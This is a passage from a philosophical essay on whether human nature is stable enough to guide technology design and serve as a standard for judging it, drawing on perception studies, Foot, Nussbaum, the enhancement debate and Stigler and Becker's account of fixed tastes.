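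Amir and Firestone find serious problems in the original data too. Segall's team excluded participants whose answers looked confused or biased, which removed more than half of some groups. With everyone included, the Zulu sample came closer to the Western ones. Most of the groups lived in rectangular houses, including the Bété of the Ivory Coast, who were among the least susceptible to the illusion. The Zulu, most of whose houses were round, were slightly more susceptible than average. One experimenter admitted feeling an urge to correct people who gave unexpected answers. A 1905 study by W. H. R. Rivers found the strongest illusion of all among the Urali and Sholaga, forest peoples of southern India.

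This makes it very unlikely that carpentry, or anything else peculiar to the West, creates the illusion. It counts less against the idea that upbringing makes the illusion somewhat stronger or weaker. Amir and Firestone argue mainly against the first idea, and the data are too unreliable to show either that groups differ or that they are alike. A chart designer can reasonably expect readers in any country to misjudge lines with fins on them, but should not assume that they will all misjudge them by the same amount.

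### Seeing circles or rectangles first

Differences were much sharper for the Coffer illusion, a drawing in which people can see either rectangles or circles. According to *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of participants in the United States and Britain saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw them first. The study had not yet been peer reviewed, according to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*.

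*Beyond Muller-Lyer* responds directly to Amir and Firestone by testing several illusions on people in Britain, the United States, a developing Namibian town and rural Namibian villages. It reports large differences, including in how people perceive the lines of the Café wall pattern. In *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, rural Namibians often failed to see what was obvious to British and American participants, and the reverse also happened. These results are a good reason to test icons and diagrams outside cities, but they are not yet good evidence about what causes the differences, because villages and cities differ in schooling, familiarity with drawings and much else besides the shapes people see every day.

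Designers also need to know whether people cannot see something or merely notice something else first. *What does it mean for culture to 'shape' cognition?* (Amir and Pitt, 2026) separates four possibilities: a culture may favour one mental process while leaving the alternatives intact, cause people to lose an unused process for good, create a new process, or have no effect. If villagers can find the rectangles in the Coffer drawing once someone points them out, their culture has only favoured seeing the circles, and an app that uses the drawing could fix the problem with a caption. If they have lost the ability to see the rectangles, the app needs a different picture.

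### From millennia to weeks

Michael Sacasas, a writer on technology and ethics, has asked how fast human nature changes. The rate varies widely among the traits that scientists can measure.

Lactase persistence is among the slower examples. After weaning, most mammals make little lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk. Some human populations with a long history of dairying have gene variants that keep adults producing it. Dairying helped the variant common in Europe spread, so this is a case of technology changing human biology, but the change took thousands of years, far too long to matter to anyone planning a dairy. A company that sells milk can treat the share of local adults who digest it easily as constant, but it can't assume the same share in another part of the world.

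Average height changes over decades. *A Century of Trends in Adult Human Height* (NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, 2016) compared people born in 1896 with people born in 1996 and found that South Korean women had gained about 20 centimetres and Iranian men about 16. Gains in some other countries were much smaller. Genes cannot spread through a population that quickly, so the main causes must be things like food and disease.

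Eyesight can change during childhood. As Amir and Firestone note, short-sightedness is more common in industrialised societies and among people who do a lot of close work, such as reading or playing computer games. Spending less time in sunlight may explain part of the connection, because people usually do close work indoors. A company that makes tablets for schools therefore has reason to worry that its product affects the eyes it is designed for, though it is unclear how much.

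Learning to read can change the brain, even in adulthood. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. The better people could read, the more strongly a region of the left visual cortex responded to writing, and areas that process speech also responded more. Most of the differences appeared even in people who had learned as adults. The researchers compared different people rather than following the same ones through lessons, so other differences between the groups might explain some of the results.

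Literacy does not alter everything about vision, however. PsyPost's *carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* quotes the psychologist Falk Huettig, who says that literacy changes how people process faces and mirror images but apparently not how they perceive illusions. Literacy may also create perceptual effects. If someone replaces the middle letters of "hand" with meaningless marks, a reader at a distance may see "hand", "head" or "hard". The same happens with Arabic text, but only to people who know Arabic. Amir and Firestone consider this one of the best candidates for an illusion that a culture created.

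A few findings suggest even faster change. Himba people who had visited a town even once showed a stronger Ebbinghaus illusion, in which surrounding circles change how large a central circle looks, than those who had never visited. But the visits may not have been the cause, because people chose whether to go, and those who had gone more often did not see a stronger illusion. The notification trial is better evidence of rapid change, at least in behaviour, because Fitz and colleagues assigned people to schedules at random. Within two weeks, those who received notifications in three batches a day were unlocking their phones less often.

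### A test for constants

A rate of change does not by itself tell a designer whether to treat a trait as constant. A trait that changes quickly may have no effect on how well the product works, and a small change may ruin a product with no margin for error. Two conditions are needed:

1. The expected change in the trait over the product's life, multiplied by how sensitive the design is to that change, stays within the designer's tolerance.
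2. The product itself does not change the trait enough to matter.

Let Δ*t* be the expected change in the trait *t*, and let *S* be the change in a design's score *W* per unit change in *t*. The first condition is |Δ*t*| × *S* ≤ *ε*, where *ε* is the largest loss the designer will accept.

Designers who cannot predict how a trait will change can sometimes choose a product that is less sensitive to it. Suppose that ageing slows a user's pointing from 150 to 180 milliseconds per bit of difficulty over the years she keeps a device. By Fitts's law, this adds 90 milliseconds to the time she takes to reach a button seven widths away, which has a difficulty of 3 bits, but only 65 milliseconds if the button is made twice as wide. A designer who can tolerate a delay of 75 milliseconds may therefore treat her pointing speed as constant only if he uses the wider button.

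Sometimes a safety requirement sets the tolerance. When a designer only has to choose between two products, the gap between their scores can set it instead, because the better product stays better as long as the two scores together move by less than the gap. In the earlier example of cockpit displays, the gap was 4 points. The ranking stayed the same when the pilots' adaptation moved the scores by 2 points in total but reversed when it moved them by 5.

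The second condition must be separate from the first because designers usually estimate Δ*t* from past records, which include the effects of older products but not of the one they are about to release. A designer who uses the last five years of data to forecast how often people will check their phones next year assumes that next year's phones will affect people much as the old ones did.

Designers can also use sensitivity to judge whether one version of a product will suit everyone, by multiplying it by the difference between users instead of the change over time. Height differences between users usually cause problems long before changes in average height do, because two colleagues may differ by more than a nation's average has changed in a century.

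### Reach

*Reach* is stable enough to design around for most consumer products. The average height of South Korean women rose by about 2 centimetres a decade over the last century. At that pace, average height would rise by less than a centimetre during the four years someone might keep a phone. Average thumb length would change by far less, and using a phone doesn't make thumbs longer. The manufacturer may still need to sell two sizes because hand size varies from person to person.

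An architect should treat height as a variable, even though a doorway has no effect on it, because average height can change a lot during a building's lifetime. Daniels's airmen averaged 175.5 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 6.2, so a doorway that 95% of them could walk through upright has to be about 186 centimetres high. If the average rose by 10 centimetres and the spread stayed the same, about half the men would have to stoop. South Korean women gained twice that height in a century, and many buildings last longer than a century. A planner of school meals has a shorter horizon but a different problem, since better food is one of the things that make children taller.

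### Attention

Attention includes several traits, some more stable than others. The limit on how much people can attend to at once seems safe to treat as constant for a phone app, which may be redesigned within a few years. An error in that assumption matters much more in a car, because a distracted driver can kill someone. Someone who buys a car at 60 and keeps it for 15 years may find the touchscreen harder to operate while driving, even if the mix of ages on the road stays the same. The manufacturer should design for older drivers from the start, since many of its younger customers will still be driving the same car when they are older.

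*Where* people direct their attention is less certain. In a 2006 experiment by Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett, Japanese participants noticed background changes faster than Americans did, while Americans noticed changes in the main object faster than changes in the background. But when Cao and colleagues repeated twelve well-known cultural comparisons in 2022, using large samples from the United States and China, most of the reported differences did not appear. A company would be unwise to build separate "Eastern" and "Western" screens on this evidence. Testing whether local users notice a warning at the edge of the display would cost much less.

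The habit of checking a phone fails the second condition, because a phone maker can change that habit through default settings, as the notification trial showed.

### The wish for approval

The *wish for approval* is the hardest of the three to test because it has no agreed unit like centimetres or milliseconds. Researchers have tracked some economic and moral preferences in the same people for years, but the stability of those preferences would not show that the wish for approval is stable too.

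The general wish for approval is probably stable enough to design around. People are unlikely to stop caring what others think of them within the life of any product, and one app is unlikely to make them stop. But the more broadly a designer describes a trait, the easier it is to treat as constant and the less it helps in choosing a design. A photo-sharing service could offer some form of approval through a public count of likes, a private count or only written comments, so the company can't choose among them just by knowing that people want approval.

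To choose between these services, the company would have to know how much its users care about a public count, but its own design can change how much they care. A survey of people who have used a public count for years would not show how much they would care without it. A better study would randomly give some new users the public count and others only comments, then move everyone to the same version and see whether the two groups still wanted different things. If they did, the company would know that the count had helped create the demand for it.

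## Human nature as a standard for judging technology

Even if a company proved that everyone wants approval, and will go on wanting it whatever the company builds, that would not be a reason to build a like counter. The company would also have to show that the want is *authoritative*, meaning that good design ought to serve it. Critics who call a product dehumanising make this kind of claim about human nature as a whole, treating it as a standard that technology can meet or fail to meet.

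### Respecting human psychology

The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris co-founded in 2018, judges products against human nature. Its *Humane Product Design* describes humane technology as treating human psychology "as a design constraint". The center argues that companies improve their products by running experiments and keeping whichever versions score best on a narrow measure, such as engagement. These tend to be the versions that best exploit people's weaknesses, even if nobody intended that. The center thinks AI makes the problem worse, because a system can model each person's vulnerabilities and adapt to them.

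The center treats human nature as a constraint on design, not as the source of its goals. It wants technology to respect vulnerabilities such as confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that fits what they already believe. A news app that served this bias would show readers only stories they agreed with. The center wants the opposite, so it cannot be taking its goals from what people are typically like. They come instead from a separate principle that designers should define "genuine thriving" carefully and build towards it. A description of the center's course is less clear, promising to teach technology that "Respects Human Nature", which could mean either working around a human weakness or serving a purpose set by human nature.

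In 2026 the center said more about what thriving involves. It convened twelve experts from law, technology and philosophy, who examined five "pillars" of humanity. Their report, *Preserving What Makes Us Human*, sets out five mandates for AI that correspond closely to the pillars. The last column of the table adds a value judgment that each mandate seems to need.

| Pillar | Mandate | Value judgment it needs |
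|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Prohibit dangerous and deceptive designs that imitate people | Human relationships are better for people than imitations of them |
| Cognitive capacities | Prompt people's thinking instead of thinking for them by default | Being able to think a problem through is worth some effort |
| Inner worlds | Do not monitor or steer thoughts and emotional states | People are entitled to mental privacy |
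| Identities | Do not copy or use anyone's identity without consent | People are entitled to control their own likeness |
| Work and contributions | Build AI to augment human work, not replace it | Work gives people something that income alone would not |

The mandate about identities hardly depends on human nature. A company that clones a singer's voice wrongs her because she did not consent, whether or not a distinctive voice is part of being human. Secretly monitoring someone's moods is wrong for much the same reason. The mandates about thinking and work depend much more on a view of what is good for people, since many people would gladly let technology do some of their thinking and work.

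The working group supports those two mandates with the idea of *friction*, the effort and discomfort that meaningful things require, and the idea that a process can matter as well as its outcome. A pupil who has a chatbot write her essay gets an essay but no practice in writing one. But a tenant who has it write a letter about a broken boiler may lose nothing he cares about, and a wheelchair user gains nothing from the friction of stairs. Effort is worth protecting when it builds an ability that the person needs or has reason to want. The two ideas help a designer ask whether it does, but they don't provide one answer for every user.

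The center's evidence that AI is eroding the pillars is uneven. *Preserving What Makes Us Deeply Human in the Age of AI* (2026), the essay that launched the project, claims that AI products decrease people's cognitive abilities. Elsewhere it says only that early research "raised questions" about harm to cognition, which is the safer claim. The essay also argues that calculators and search engines changed how people think without replacing thought, whereas people can now hand over whole processes of thinking. But a calculator does replace the whole process of long division. AI differs in how much thinking people can hand over, and a large difference may still matter a great deal.

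The same essay calls the pillars what makes people "deeply, and even uniquely, human", but uniqueness adds nothing to the case. Many animals form lasting attachments, and friendship is no less valuable for that. Only humans forge signatures, which does not make forgery valuable. If an AI system came to reason as well as a person, people would no longer be unique in that ability, but they would have as much reason as before to keep using it.

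### Tarnoff and Weigel's objection

Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel attacked the center's whole approach in their essay "Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself" (2018). They call Harris and his allies "tech humanists" and point out that making computers more human is an old ambition in Silicon Valley. In 1972 Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, called for computing that served human interests. Steve Jobs, who admired Brand, sold that idea as the Macintosh and later the iPhone. Tarnoff and Weigel argue that the effort to humanise computing produced the devices that tech humanists now find dehumanising.

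Much of the essay is about ownership, but it also contains a philosophical argument:

1. Human nature changes as people change their tools.
2. Something that changes cannot be a stable basis for evaluating technology.
3. Therefore, human nature cannot be such a basis.
4. Anyone who claims to say what human nature is gains power to tell other people how they should be.
5. Therefore, society as a whole should decide how to live with technology, instead of leaving the decision to experts on what is human.

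They recommend replacing tech humanism with the idea of people as cyborgs, which they borrow from Haraway. Michael Sacasas answered them in *Cyborg Discourse is Useless*, a post on his blog The Frailest Thing. He agrees that technology companies can easily absorb the center's message and grow stronger from it. But he objects to the philosophical argument and to popular talk of cyborgs, which he distinguishes from Haraway's own work.

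### How fast a standard may change

To support their first premise, Tarnoff and Weigel cite research by the evolutionary scientist Mary Marzke suggesting that the human hand evolved to handle stone tools. They add that a reader's grandmother probably has better handwriting than the reader but types more slowly. Sacasas checked the article about hands. According to the article, nobody can directly determine whether hands evolved as an adaptation to toolmaking, and the process it describes took many millennia. He asks how quickly human nature is supposed to change, and whether that is too fast for it to guide anyone's judgment of a new product.

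Of the two examples, the hand changed too slowly to matter to anyone choosing a phone. Handwriting changed within two generations, but it is a skill. The grandmother could have learned to type and her grandchild could learn to write neatly, because both have hands that can learn new movements. Tarnoff and Weigel's first premise is true if "human nature" includes skills and habits, and also true, over a much longer period, if it means inherited anatomy. But neither reading implies that people's basic needs will change before a product wears out.

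Most of the experts surveyed in Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* expect faster change. They predicted that adapting to AI would change people's "native capacities and behaviors" in a deep and meaningful or even dramatic way by 2035. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, and it combines behaviours, which can change in weeks, with capacities that may hardly change in a lifetime.

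The second premise is false as it stands, because a standard only has to stay fixed while someone is using it, and people can revise it afterwards. Children's feet grow, for example, but a parent can still tell that this year's shoes are too tight. Sacasas makes this point when he asks why technology should not be judged by what suits "the sorts of creatures we presently are".

A narrower version of the premise still holds. When a technology changes one of the traits people judge it by, they can still judge it by traits it has left alone. Suppose a pair of shoes slowly deformed the wearer's feet until the shoes no longer hurt. They would be comfortable but still bad shoes, so comfort would no longer be a good test. The wearer could still notice that she walked worse than before, because the shoes had not changed the value of walking.

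In a 2026 essay, the Center for Humane Technology argues that chatbots which constantly agree with people can make the ordinary friction of human company feel like a nuisance. If that happens to someone, his preference for the chatbot is poor evidence that it is good for him. But he can still judge it by other standards, such as how well he sleeps and whether anyone would come if he fell ill. Only a technology that changed all his standards at once would leave him with nothing to judge it by.

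### Who gets to say what is human

Tarnoff and Weigel's argument about power is stronger. They quote Harris as saying that "we" have a moral responsibility to steer people's thoughts ethically, and Roger McNamee, an adviser to the center, as saying that Facebook appeals to "your lizard brain". They also object to comparing phone use to a disease, because people don't vote on how to treat a disease. A child with autism may stare at a screen around other people because it makes their company bearable, and an expert who diagnosed him with an unhealthy habit would be taking away something he needs.

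The center's advice has included turning off app notifications, but doing so left people in the notification trial more anxious, so an expert who understands a weakness correctly can still misjudge the remedy.

Facebook is a clearer example of how a powerful company can adopt a standard and decide what it means. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would aim for "time well spent", a phrase from Harris's earlier campaign, and would favour interactions between friends over public content. Time on the platform fell by around 5%, or 50 million hours a day. Tarnoff and Weigel argue that this was still good business, because messages between friends help Facebook estimate how close two people are, which improves both the feed and the targeting of advertisements.

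An essay in The New Atlantis suggests that the change may have made things worse. Facebook had tested it earlier in countries such as Sri Lanka, where false rumours about Muslims spread on the platform and mobs later burned mosques, shops and homes. The new feed promoted posts from friends and family that would "spark conversation", which inflammatory rumours do very well. Contact with friends is plausibly good for people, but the company had replaced it with something it could count.

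None of this shows that claims about human nature always help the powerful. A claim gives someone power over others only if that person can act on it, and Harris could not have changed anyone's feed without Facebook. The opposite claim is just as useful to a company. Sacasas notes that "we have always been cyborgs" works well as an argument for accepting whatever is on sale. He also offers a good counterexample, the critic Lewis Mumford, who in the 1960s rejected the idea that tools made humans what they are. Mumford thought that idea had helped a small group gain control of large technical systems, and he used his own account of human nature to attack those systems.

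The worry about power is better treated as a reason to involve more people. Eleven of the twelve members of the center's working group are listed with institutions in the United States, Britain or Canada. The group's five pillars may well matter everywhere, but its membership is a poor sample for testing whether they do.

### What a verdict needs

Democracy determines who makes decisions about technology, but those people still need reasons for what they decide. Sacasas asks what Tarnoff and Weigel would say if most people were content to trade their data for convenience. Tarnoff and Weigel could answer that people have never had a real alternative, since a few firms own the platforms. But then they would need some idea of what people would be better off choosing.

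Tarnoff and Weigel's essay relies on such ideas throughout. They defend the autistic child's screen because it may be "life-saving", which is a judgment about what is good for him. They call our species "essentially technological", and Sacasas replies that this is one more account of what humans essentially are. The word "essentially" may be a slip, but their conclusion needs more than the claim that people everywhere use tools. They argue that because using technology is part of being human, everyone should have a basic right to help decide how people live with it. This infers how people ought to live from human nature, which is the kind of reasoning they criticise in Harris.

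Sacasas concludes that anyone who wants to restrict a technology thinks it is bad for people, given some view, perhaps unstated, of "what people are for". The first part is nearly right, although a factory that poisons a river may be bad mainly for the fish. Someone who says a product is bad for people must have some idea of what is good for them, but they don't need a view of what people are for. Two people can agree that a phone harms its owner by keeping her awake, even if only one of them believes that human life has a purpose. Judging a product requires only a partial view of human good, often a very small part.

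Human nature can also be used to forecast how people will respond to a technology, which requires no view of the good. Such a forecast can be right even if the trait it relies on is deplorable. The New Atlantis essay faults Silicon Valley for optimistically assuming that information enlightens people and connection makes them kinder, and it advises cheering for Dr Jekyll but betting on Mr Hyde. Yet the essay also warns that a London economist and a Pakistani shepherd may respond to the same design in very different ways, so a company would need to know more than that people are often cruel.

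### From what is typical to what is good

Sacasas's argument shows that critics of technology need some view of what is good for people. It does not show that facts about human nature can supply one. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that moral writers pass from saying what *is* the case to saying what *ought* to be without explaining how they got there. Consider this argument:

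1. People typically want approval.
2. Therefore, designers ought to help people get approval.

The conclusion requires another premise, such as that designers ought to help people get whatever they typically want. That premise is false, because people typically want to hear that their rivals have failed, and designers have no obligation to help them with that. A better premise would specify which wants are worth serving, but we can't learn this by surveying what people typically want.

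In an essay published in 1874, after his death, John Stuart Mill attacked the advice to follow nature. If "nature" means everything that happens, the advice is empty because nobody can depart from it. If it means only what happens without human interference, the advice is absurd because every plough and every medicine departs from it. A critic who calls a phone unnatural faces the same problem, since nothing is unnatural in the first sense and even spectacles are unnatural in the second.

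Even if the objection is correct, facts about people can still help designers act on values they already hold. For example, a designer who accepts that she should not injure anyone can conclude from people's need for sleep that she should not build an alarm that wakes them every hour.

### Natural goodness

The British philosopher Philippa Foot thought that the gap between facts and values is smaller than Hume's readers suppose, at least for living things. Her book *Natural Goodness* (2001) builds on the American philosopher Michael Thompson's work on how people describe forms of life, in sentences such as "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying". This sentence describes how mayflies live when things go as they should, so it is true even though most mayflies die before they can breed.

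Foot's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. True descriptions of this kind say how a species lives, and some of them mention features that play a part in its life. A peacock's bright tail helps him find a mate, whereas a patch of colour on another bird's head may do nothing.
2. An individual that lacks a feature of the first sort is defective in that respect. A wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt has something wrong with it.
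3. Human beings live by cooperating, and they need to be able to rely on each other's word.
4. Therefore, a person who breaks promises lightly has a defect too, this time of the will.

Foot gives the example of the nineteenth-century explorer Nicholas Miklouho-Maclay, whose servant agreed to work for him only on condition that nobody photographed him. One day Maclay found the man asleep. Maclay badly wanted a picture, and the servant would never have known, but he kept his word. Foot asks why he was right to do so, given that the photograph would have done no obvious harm. She answers that people could not live well together if promises bound them only while someone was watching.

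Foot's theory evaluates people, so it would apply to a technology only through what the technology does to them. An app that made it easy to cancel on friends at the last minute might be bad by her theory if its users became unreliable. The theory appeals to people who distrust satisfaction surveys because it could judge the app bad even if its users were entirely satisfied with it.

Foot and Thompson call an individual defective for departing from its kind, an inference that Hull's argument about species was meant to rule out. Thompson replies that his statements about kinds are not biological hypotheses. An observer must already have some idea of how a kind of animal lives to see that one is eating or growing rather than just changing. He may be right, but such an idea could have too little content to guide how anyone should live.

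Another difficulty is that traits evolved because they helped ancestors leave descendants, and jealousy or a readiness to attack outsiders may have done so as reliably as keeping promises did. Foot answers that human good involves more than survival and reproduction, so a person who chooses to have no children need not be defective. That seems right, but she cannot derive it from a description of how the species reproduces without also judging which parts of human life are worth having.

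In 1995 the philosopher John McDowell illustrated the problem with a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf learns that wolves need to hunt in packs, but wonders why it should join in when it could let the others do the work. Another fact about wolves will not answer that question. People can ask the same kind of question whenever someone tells them that a habit is natural. Foot's account works best for explaining why a trait that people already respect, such as reliability, matters so much, and is less convincing as a way to settle which traits deserve respect.

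### Capabilities

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum also draws on Aristotle but starts from values. She lists ten *capabilities*, things that every person should be able to do or be:

- live a life of normal length
- have good health
- move about safely and be secure against violence
- use the senses, imagination and thought
- form emotional attachments
- plan one's own life
- live with and for others, with self-respect
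- live with concern for animals and the natural world
- play
- have some control over one's political and material surroundings

A capability differs from a *functioning*, which is what a person actually does. The economist Amartya Sen, who developed the approach before her, compared a person who fasts with one who starves. Both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. Similarly, a phone whose owner cannot switch off the alerts may interrupt as often as one whose owner leaves them on. A designer who counted only interruptions would then rate the two phones equally, but on this approach the first is worse.

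In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum chooses her list of capabilities by asking which human abilities a decent society should protect. She denies that she derives the list from human nature, since people are born able to develop all sorts of abilities, including the ability to be cruel. The is-ought objection, that values cannot be derived from facts, therefore does not apply to her list. Facts about people matter later, for instance when psychologists find out what an infant needs to become capable of attachment as an adult.

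Nussbaum's approach also handles the cases of the pupil and the tenant better than a general respect for friction does. She lets adults decide whether to use a capability but would require children to use some capabilities, since a child who never practises reading will not be able to read later. A school could therefore reasonably stop a chatbot from writing its pupils' essays. The tenant can already write a letter, so nobody needs to make him write one himself.

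Tarnoff and Weigel could still ask who gave Nussbaum the right to draw up the list. She offers it for revision, hopes that people with different religions and philosophies can each accept it for their own reasons, and leaves legislatures and courts to decide how much of each capability a country must guarantee. She does not simply ask people what they want, partly because people with few options may have learned to want little. Her list is therefore defensible but disputable, which is probably the best any standard of this kind can be. It also gives designers little help when two capabilities conflict, as when a tracking app makes a teenager safer but leaves her less room to plan her own day.

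### Changing human nature on purpose

The enhancement debate is about whether to change human traits deliberately, for example by editing genes. People in this debate cannot avoid asking whether human nature has authority as a standard, because the trait they would use as the standard is the one they might change.

The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that biotechnology threatens human nature and, through it, equal rights. He defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that arise from genetic rather than environmental factors. He believes that people are owed equal respect because of something they share apart from accidental differences such as skin colour and talent. He calls this "Factor X" and describes it as a combination of reason, language, emotion and other traits, rather than any single one.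 He fears that the belief in human equality might not last if some people could buy better versions of these traits for their children.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raises a different worry in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001, in English 2003). A daughter whose parents chose her genes to make her musical might be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life. Parents also influence children by raising them, but a teenager can challenge and reject her upbringing, which she cannot do with her genes. Habermas makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can safely assume the child would consent.

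The American philosopher Allen Buchanan replied to such arguments in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). He makes three points that bear on human nature as a standard:

1. Human nature includes bad traits as well as good ones, so the fact that an enhancement would alter it is no objection. Someone has to say what is valuable about the trait.
2. Evolution does not produce finely balanced designs that any interference would ruin. It works with whatever is available, leaves many traits far from ideal, and does not aim at anyone's happiness.
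3. People have enhanced themselves for millennia through literacy, numeracy, science and institutions, and nobody thinks these took away their humanity.

The first point seems decisive against anyone who treats "it would change human nature" as an argument in itself. Fukuyama can reply that he has named what is valuable, equal dignity, but he defines his Factor X so loosely that it is hard to tell which interventions would damage it. Buchanan also argues that equal moral status plausibly depends on passing a threshold, such as being able to act for reasons. A person far above the threshold would then have no more rights than one just above it, just as clever people have no more rights than others now. This answers the moral question better than the political one, because people with an advantage have often refused to treat others as equals despite moral arguments that they should.

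Buchanan's second point supports less than it may seem to, because a badly designed body can still be easy to make worse. He accepts this and recommends practical precautions, such as preferring reversible changes that stay within the range already found among people. A phone maker could adopt the same rules without any theory of human nature.

Habermas's argument is harder for Buchanan to dismiss because it concerns one person's power over another, not what is typical of humans. It also applies outside genetics. A company whose product shapes a six-year-old's tastes has influenced someone who could not argue back. But nobody chooses the genes or the early childhood they start with, and a daughter whose parents chose her genes for musical talent could still refuse to practise. Habermas therefore needs to show that a parent's intention takes away freedom that chance would have left her.

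Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) proposed a test for people who defend human traits as they are. Someone who thinks that increasing a trait would be bad, and that reducing it would not be good either, has to explain why the present level is about right. Body temperature has such an explanation, since the body's chemistry works better at 37°C than at 34°C or 40°C. Forgetting may have one too, since people who remembered every insult would find it hard to forgive, but anyone who defends forgetting has to give that reason rather than simply say that forgetting is human.

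The dispute has carried over into the ethics of AI. The Hastings Center's *Don’t Settle for Plastic Flowers* describes a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, modelled on the President's Council on Bioethics that Leon Kass chaired from 2001 to 2005. The council's first publication, *Offloading Ourselves*, appeals to concerns that arise from "our shared human nature". Its stated starting assumptions include opposition to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The council also warns that people who get used to imitations of care, as someone might get used to plastic flowers, may become impatient with the real thing. This more modest claim is a prediction about habits that researchers could test, and it does not depend on an appeal to human nature or opposition to transhumanism.

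### *Magnifica humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV has made a religious case for valuing human limits. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the letter is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", and he signed it on 15 May 2026. That was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the industrial economy.

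According to the Vatican's Dicastery for Laity, Family and Life, the encyclical devotes considerable space to criticising transhumanism and *posthumanism*, a family of views that look beyond the human being as we know it. The Pope says both interpret progress as overcoming human limits. He values fragility and finitude as conditions in which relationships, care, and openness to God and other people can flourish.

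Anyone can accept part of this argument. Parents and children become attached partly because infants are helpless, and a person who never needed anything from others would have fewer occasions to trust them. But this doesn't mean that every limit is worth keeping. An old man with reading glasses depends less on his grandchildren and can still be close to them. Someone who accepts the argument would have to ask what a particular limit makes possible, much as Bostrom and Ord's test requires.

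The other part depends on faith. Christians who believe that God made human beings for a purpose can answer Hume's complaint, because in their view a description of human nature already includes what people are meant to be. Someone without that belief has no reason to accept this answer but may still agree with many of the conclusions.

The encyclical also bears on Tarnoff and Weigel's argument. In paragraph 110, as the Dicastery quotes it, the Pope calls AI "an environment in which we are immersed", which is close to how many STS scholars describe technology. He evidently thinks this view is compatible with judging AI by what is good for human beings. In the same paragraph he calls for "disarming" AI, which includes freeing it from monopolies and breaking "the equivalence between technical power and the right to govern". Tarnoff and Weigel want much the same but expect talk of human nature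 to hinder it. Pope Leo bases the demand on an account of human nature, though he heads a church that has long claimed the authority to say what that nature is.

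## The case for taking preferences as given, and the objections

Many economists avoid arguments about human nature by asking only what each person wants. They represent a person by a *preference ordering*, which ranks the options that person might have. They usually treat the ordering as *exogenous*, meaning it formed outside the market or policy they study. A preference is *endogenous* if the market or policy helped to form it. McPherson (1984) wrote that in standard economic theory the person simply is this ordering, and that a great deal depends on the ordering staying fixed.

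Economists who defend taking preferences as given argue that this assumption explains behaviour better than appeals to changing tastes do, keeps theories testable and policies comparable, and leaves people to decide for themselves what is good for them. A designer who treats users' preferences as fixed could use any of these arguments, but they support different conclusions.

### Why a listener wants more music

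In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no arguing about tastes"), the Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977) compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains. Nobody argues about either, they say, because both will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. People usually take the Latin proverb in the title to mean instead that tastes differ and that nobody can reason anyone else out of theirs. When behaviour changes, Stigler and Becker want economists to look for a change in prices or incomes.

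Tastes seem to change. The economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker answer that people ultimately want the appreciation of music, not records or concert tickets, and that they produce this appreciation for themselves out of goods, time and skill. The *shadow price* of appreciation is what a person gives up to produce one more unit of it.

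Suppose a woman could earn $20 an hour by working instead of listening to music. As a beginner she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of music, so a unit costs her $20. After some years she hears more in the same pieces and gets four units an hour, so a unit costs $5. She now wants more appreciation because it costs less, even though she values a unit of it, compared with everything else in her life, exactly as she did before.

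Listening now also builds skill that makes later listening more rewarding, and this lowers the price further:

shadow price = *w*/*MP* − *A*

*w* is her hourly wage, *MP* is the appreciation an extra hour produces, and *A* is the value of the time she will save later because of the skill she gains now. If *A* is $4 for the beginner, the net cost of a unit is $16, which may be why she sits through a difficult quartet she does not yet enjoy much.

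In the model, her appreciation rises as its price falls, but her hours of listening may not. If she goes from 2 units of appreciation a week to 12, her listening time rises from two hours to three. If she goes from 2 units to only 6, it falls to an hour and a half. Stigler and Becker conclude that people are more likely to spend more and more time on music if their demand for appreciation responds strongly to its price.

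Heroin works the other way, because each dose makes later doses less effective. A user who once got 10 units of euphoria from 10 doses may later take 14 doses to get 7, though his taste for euphoria has not changed. Stigler and Becker explain some customs in a similar way. Older people may keep old habits because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones, even if their tastes are the same as young people's.

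Some evidence supports the part about skill. *Demand*, a survey of research on why people consume music and other arts, cites an Italian study in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians mostly kept to popular music. But people who already liked many kinds of music may have been more likely to take up an instrument, so the study cannot show that practice broadened anyone's listening.

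The explanation is useful to designers even if tastes sometimes change. When a company rearranges the menus of a familiar program, longtime users complain. They may prefer the old layout itself, or they may have spent years learning it. If they are complaining about lost skill, the complaints should fade with practice, and new users should not share them. In that case, the company would be wrong to conclude that users permanently prefer the old menus.

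However, Stigler and Becker's model does not give designers the fixed input they need, which is demand for a particular product. In the model, the taste for music appreciation stays constant, but products can change people's skills and therefore what they buy. A company that makes a music app would still have to work out how each version will alter its users' demand. Stigler and Becker explain fashion by a stable desire for social distinction, but that desire, like the general wish for approval, is little help in choosing a design.

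### Explanations that fit anything

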